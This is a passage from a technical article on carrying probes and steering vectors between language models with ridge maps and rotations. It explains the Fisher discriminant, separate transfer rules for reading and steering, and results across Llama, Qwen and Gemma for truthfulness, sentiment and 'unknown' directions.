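In the paper's own results, the ridge map lowered the score from 0.820 with no map to 0.786, even though at most 1.7% of a new hidden state lay outside the directions covered by the fitting texts. This suggests that complete loss isn't always the main problem. The paper suggests that the cause is uneven rescaling within the covered directions, which also turned the vector by 19 degrees in the example above.

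The evidence on rotations is mixed. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, rotations predicted the target model's hidden states worse than maps fitted on shuffled pairs did, with an R² of −0.56 against −0.27 on TruthfulQA. However, R² is a harsh test for rotations because, unlike ridge regression, they can't move uncertain predictions closer to the average.

Poppi and colleagues found that rotations reduced unsafe images more than ridge maps did in nearly every case, and often more than the native direction did. With Llama-3.1-8B as the source, a rotation lowered the share of unsafe images from Flux1-Schnell to 3.8% with little loss of quality. In Z-Image-Turbo it lowered the share to 0.2%, but the images matched their captions less well than those made with a random vector, so at least some of the reduction probably came from disturbing the generator.

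## Why a direction transfers better for reading than for steering, November 2026

When Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on ordinary questions, their sentiment probe kept about 80% of its above-chance accuracy in other models, but their refusal vector kept only 54% of its effect. This may be because sentiment and refusal are different concepts, or because steering needs a more accurate map than reading does. To distinguish between these explanations, Sadeghi and Becker transferred a probe and a steering vector for the same concept between the same models. They mainly tested truthfulness, using TruthfulQA, and sentiment, using Yelp reviews.

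### The best probe is not the best steering vector

A probe w scores each hidden state h as w·h. It works well if texts with the concept score much higher than texts without it, relative to how much scores vary within each group. The usual steering vector is Δμ, the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, which does not depend on that variation.

Suppose Δμ = (2, 1), and the hidden states in each group have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1/4 along the second. The groups differ more along the first axis, but that axis is much noisier, so a good probe relies mainly on the second. If we use Δμ as the probe, the groups' average scores are 1.2 standard deviations apart. The probe (0.5, 4) separates them by 2.2 standard deviations. But adding (0.5, 4) to a hidden state hardly moves it along the first axis, where the groups differ most.

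Statisticians call the better probe the Fisher discriminant. It equals Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups. Here that means dividing each coordinate of Δμ by its variance. Sadeghi and Becker use a family of directions that runs from this discriminant to the difference of means:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1.

A small λ corrects strongly for the variation within groups, and a very large λ gives Δμ. λ is measured in multiples of τ, the average variance per dimension. Real hidden states have more dimensions than there are texts for estimating Σ, so Σ has no inverse and the exact discriminant can't be computed. A moderate λ also solves this problem.

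For steering, Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions when their side effects were equal, so that none had an advantage just from disturbing the model more. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering, on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. This equalises the disturbance only on neutral text, so two directions could still disrupt the task's own prompts to different degrees.

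For both concepts in all three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B), the best probes were near λ = τ. The best steering vectors were closer to Δμ, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The best probes had an AUROC of 96% to 98%, which is how often they scored a random text with the concept above one without it. Guessing gives 50%, and Δμ reached 60% to 89%. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21% to 64% of Δμ's steering effect.

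A rough calculation predicts most of this pattern, assuming that only the part of a push along Δμ changes the behaviour. The directions at the probe end of the family have a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the limit on side effects allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them, which is not enough to compensate.

For sentiment, the probe was first given up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. With these different texts, the best probe seemed to steer about as well as Δμ, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. When the probe was given the steering prompts instead, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best probes were still closer to the discriminant than the best steering vectors were.

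### Two rules for carrying a direction

A steering vector v is a difference between two hidden states, so it goes forward through the map from source to target and becomes Mv, as derived at the start of this article. A probe has a different job. In the target, it should give each text the same score that the original probe gives it in the source. To find it, we need the reverse map, which estimates the source's hidden state s from the target's hidden state t:

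s ≈ Nt + c.

Putting this into the source's probe score gives

w·s ≈ w·(Nt + c) = (Nᵀw)·t + w·c.

The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect which texts score higher. The carried probe is therefore Nᵀw, the original probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. Chen and colleagues used the same two rules earlier, but they tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models.

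Suppose the target's hidden state is the source's with the first coordinate doubled, so M = diag(2, 1) and N = diag(0.5, 1). The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). In the source, adding (1, 1) moves the state (3, 2) to (4, 3). The corresponding target states are (6, 2) and (8, 3), and their difference is (2, 1), which matches the transferred vector.

The target model doubles the first coordinate, so converting the probe (1, 1) halves its first weight, giving (0.5, 1). The original probe gave the source state (3, 2) a score of 3 + 2 = 5, and the converted probe gives the corresponding target state (6, 2) the same score, 0.5 × 6 + 2 = 5.

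Using the wrong rule can change which text scores higher. In the source model, the probe (1, 1) scores the state (3, 2) at 5 and the state (2, 4) at 6. If we carry the probe forward as (2, 1), the corresponding target states, (6, 2) and (4, 4), score 14 and 12.

The two rules agree when the map is a rotation Q. The reverse of a rotation is its transpose, so N = Qᵀ and Nᵀw = Qw, the same result as the steering rule. In the quarter-turn example, a refusal probe and a refusal vector both change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The rules differ only if the map stretches or shears the space, as ridge maps do.

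When N comes from ridge regression, Nᵀw is exactly the probe we would get by using ridge regression to predict the source probe's score from the target's hidden states on the same texts. In effect, the source's probe labels the neutral texts, and a new probe is trained on those labels. The new probe can use anything in the target's hidden states that predicts the score, even if the two models represent the concept somewhat differently, which probably makes probes easier to transfer. Errors in a probe also matter only along directions in which the texts vary, whereas an error in any direction of a steering vector may disturb the model.

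Armstrong and colleagues also used the steering rule to transfer their correctness and sentiment probes. This can work because both probes were differences of means. The rule turns the source model's difference of means into an estimate of the target model's, which can then serve as a probe in the target.

### The test between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text and transferred directions between all six ordered pairs of the three models. For reading, they transferred the source's probe at the λ that worked best in the target, and calculated how much of the native probe's above-chance AUROC it kept. For steering, they transferred Δμ and calculated its effect as a share of the native Δμ's effect when both had the same side effect. The truthfulness effect was the change in how strongly the model preferred a true answer to the best false one, and the sentiment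 effect was the change in its preference for positive over negative words.

They also tested a third concept, "unknown", using factual questions. Its direction separates questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts from those it answered correctly at least once. They measured its steering effect as the increase in "I don't know" answers on questions where the model's wrong answers had been unstable. The table gives all the results in percent.

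| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering | Unknown, probe | Unknown, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 | 92 | 40 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 | 92 | 57 |
| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 | 89 | 30 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 | 91 | 40 |
| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 | 95 | 32 |
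| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 | 96 | 79 |

For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of native performance, while transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93%. The steering vector kept less than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. For "unknown", probes kept 89% to 96% and steering vectors kept 30% to 79%.

Using the wrong rule made transfer much worse in some pairs. Probes carried into Gemma with the steering rule had between −10% and 17% of native performance. Steering vectors carried out of Gemma with the probe rule had between −13% and 7% of their native effect.

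The gap between reading and steering is less certain than the count of 11 out of 12 suggests. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call 80% or more strong sharing and less than 50% weak sharing. By this rule, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. Only the transfer of truthfulness from Llama to Gemma showed strong sharing of the probe and weak sharing of the steering vector. The cases also come from just three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects many cases.

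AUROC also makes the probes look better than they are, because it can't exceed 100%. If the native probe has an AUROC of 97% and the carried probe separates the two groups only two thirds as well, the carried probe's AUROC is still about 90%, so it appears to keep 84% of the native performance. Carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the native separation for truthfulness and sentiment, and by this measure they beat steering in nine of 12 cases. For "unknown", they kept 82% to 92% and still beat steering in all six pairs.

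The main comparison also uses different directions for reading and steering. When Sadeghi and Becker steered with the direction at 10τ instead of Δμ, three of the six truthfulness transfers had nearly the full effect of the target's own direction at 10τ. The other three had only 40% to 50% of that effect.

Part of the loss may come from how poorly the maps fit the relevant texts. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target's hidden states on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Armstrong and colleagues recovered nearly the full effect of refusal vectors once their maps covered the relevant texts, so better coverage might also narrow the gap here. But poor fit doesn't predict which transfers failed. For truthfulness, the two maps into Gemma fitted the truthfulness texts best, yet they gave the weakest steering. Refitting the maps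 with some TruthfulQA answers and reviews would show how much of the gap remains.

A transferred vector can also steer well without resembling the native one. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector, although their cosines with it were −0.17 and −0.02. As with the emotion vectors in Qwen3-VL, the likely reason is that most of the native vector's length lies in directions that have little to do with the concept.

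### What a successful probe can show

If a probe transfers, the target's hidden states contain the information that the probe detects in the source. This is evidence of shared structure, especially when the map between the models was learned from neutral text. But the target's later layers may not use that information, or may use it differently. Claims that models share a representation are weaker when they rest on probes alone, because a truth direction can separate true texts from false ones in both models even if steering along it affects their outputs differently.

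In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model will answer a reasoning problem correctly. Across 14 models, a probe trained on one model predicted another model's success with 66% accuracy. When they removed the probe's directions from a model's hidden states, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the model's answers changed, depending on which problems they used. They conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

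This is weak evidence, because always guessing the more common outcome would give 62.9% accuracy. The 1.5% figure also comes from only five problems, the ones that all 14 models solved. And a model may encode a problem's difficulty without using it to choose an answer, so its answers could stay the same even if that information affects something else, such as whether the model expresses doubt.

A direction can work for reading but not for steering even within one model. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) transferred a direction for a source's authority between questions about states and questions about countries. As a probe, the direction still had an AUROC of at least 99.5%, but adding it barely changed which source the model relied on. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a similar case in tool-using agents,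 where a probe reached 99% but the model still failed to act.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found a related gap for whole hidden states. In three pairs of models, the target state closest to a converted state, out of 20 candidates, was the right one 45% to 50% of the time. Inserting the converted states while the target model was writing moved its text measurably toward the source model's question in only one pair. With 30 trials per pair, the test could easily have missed a small effect in the other two.

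A failed probe can be just as misleading, because it can make models seem to have little in common even when a steering direction transfers between them. Gemma's difference of means hardly works as a probe, with an AUROC of about 60% for truthfulness and 63% for sentiment. When Sadeghi and Becker carried it into Llama and Qwen by the probe rule, its AUROC was only 52% to 58%. When they carried the same direction by the steering rule, it had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own steering vectors.
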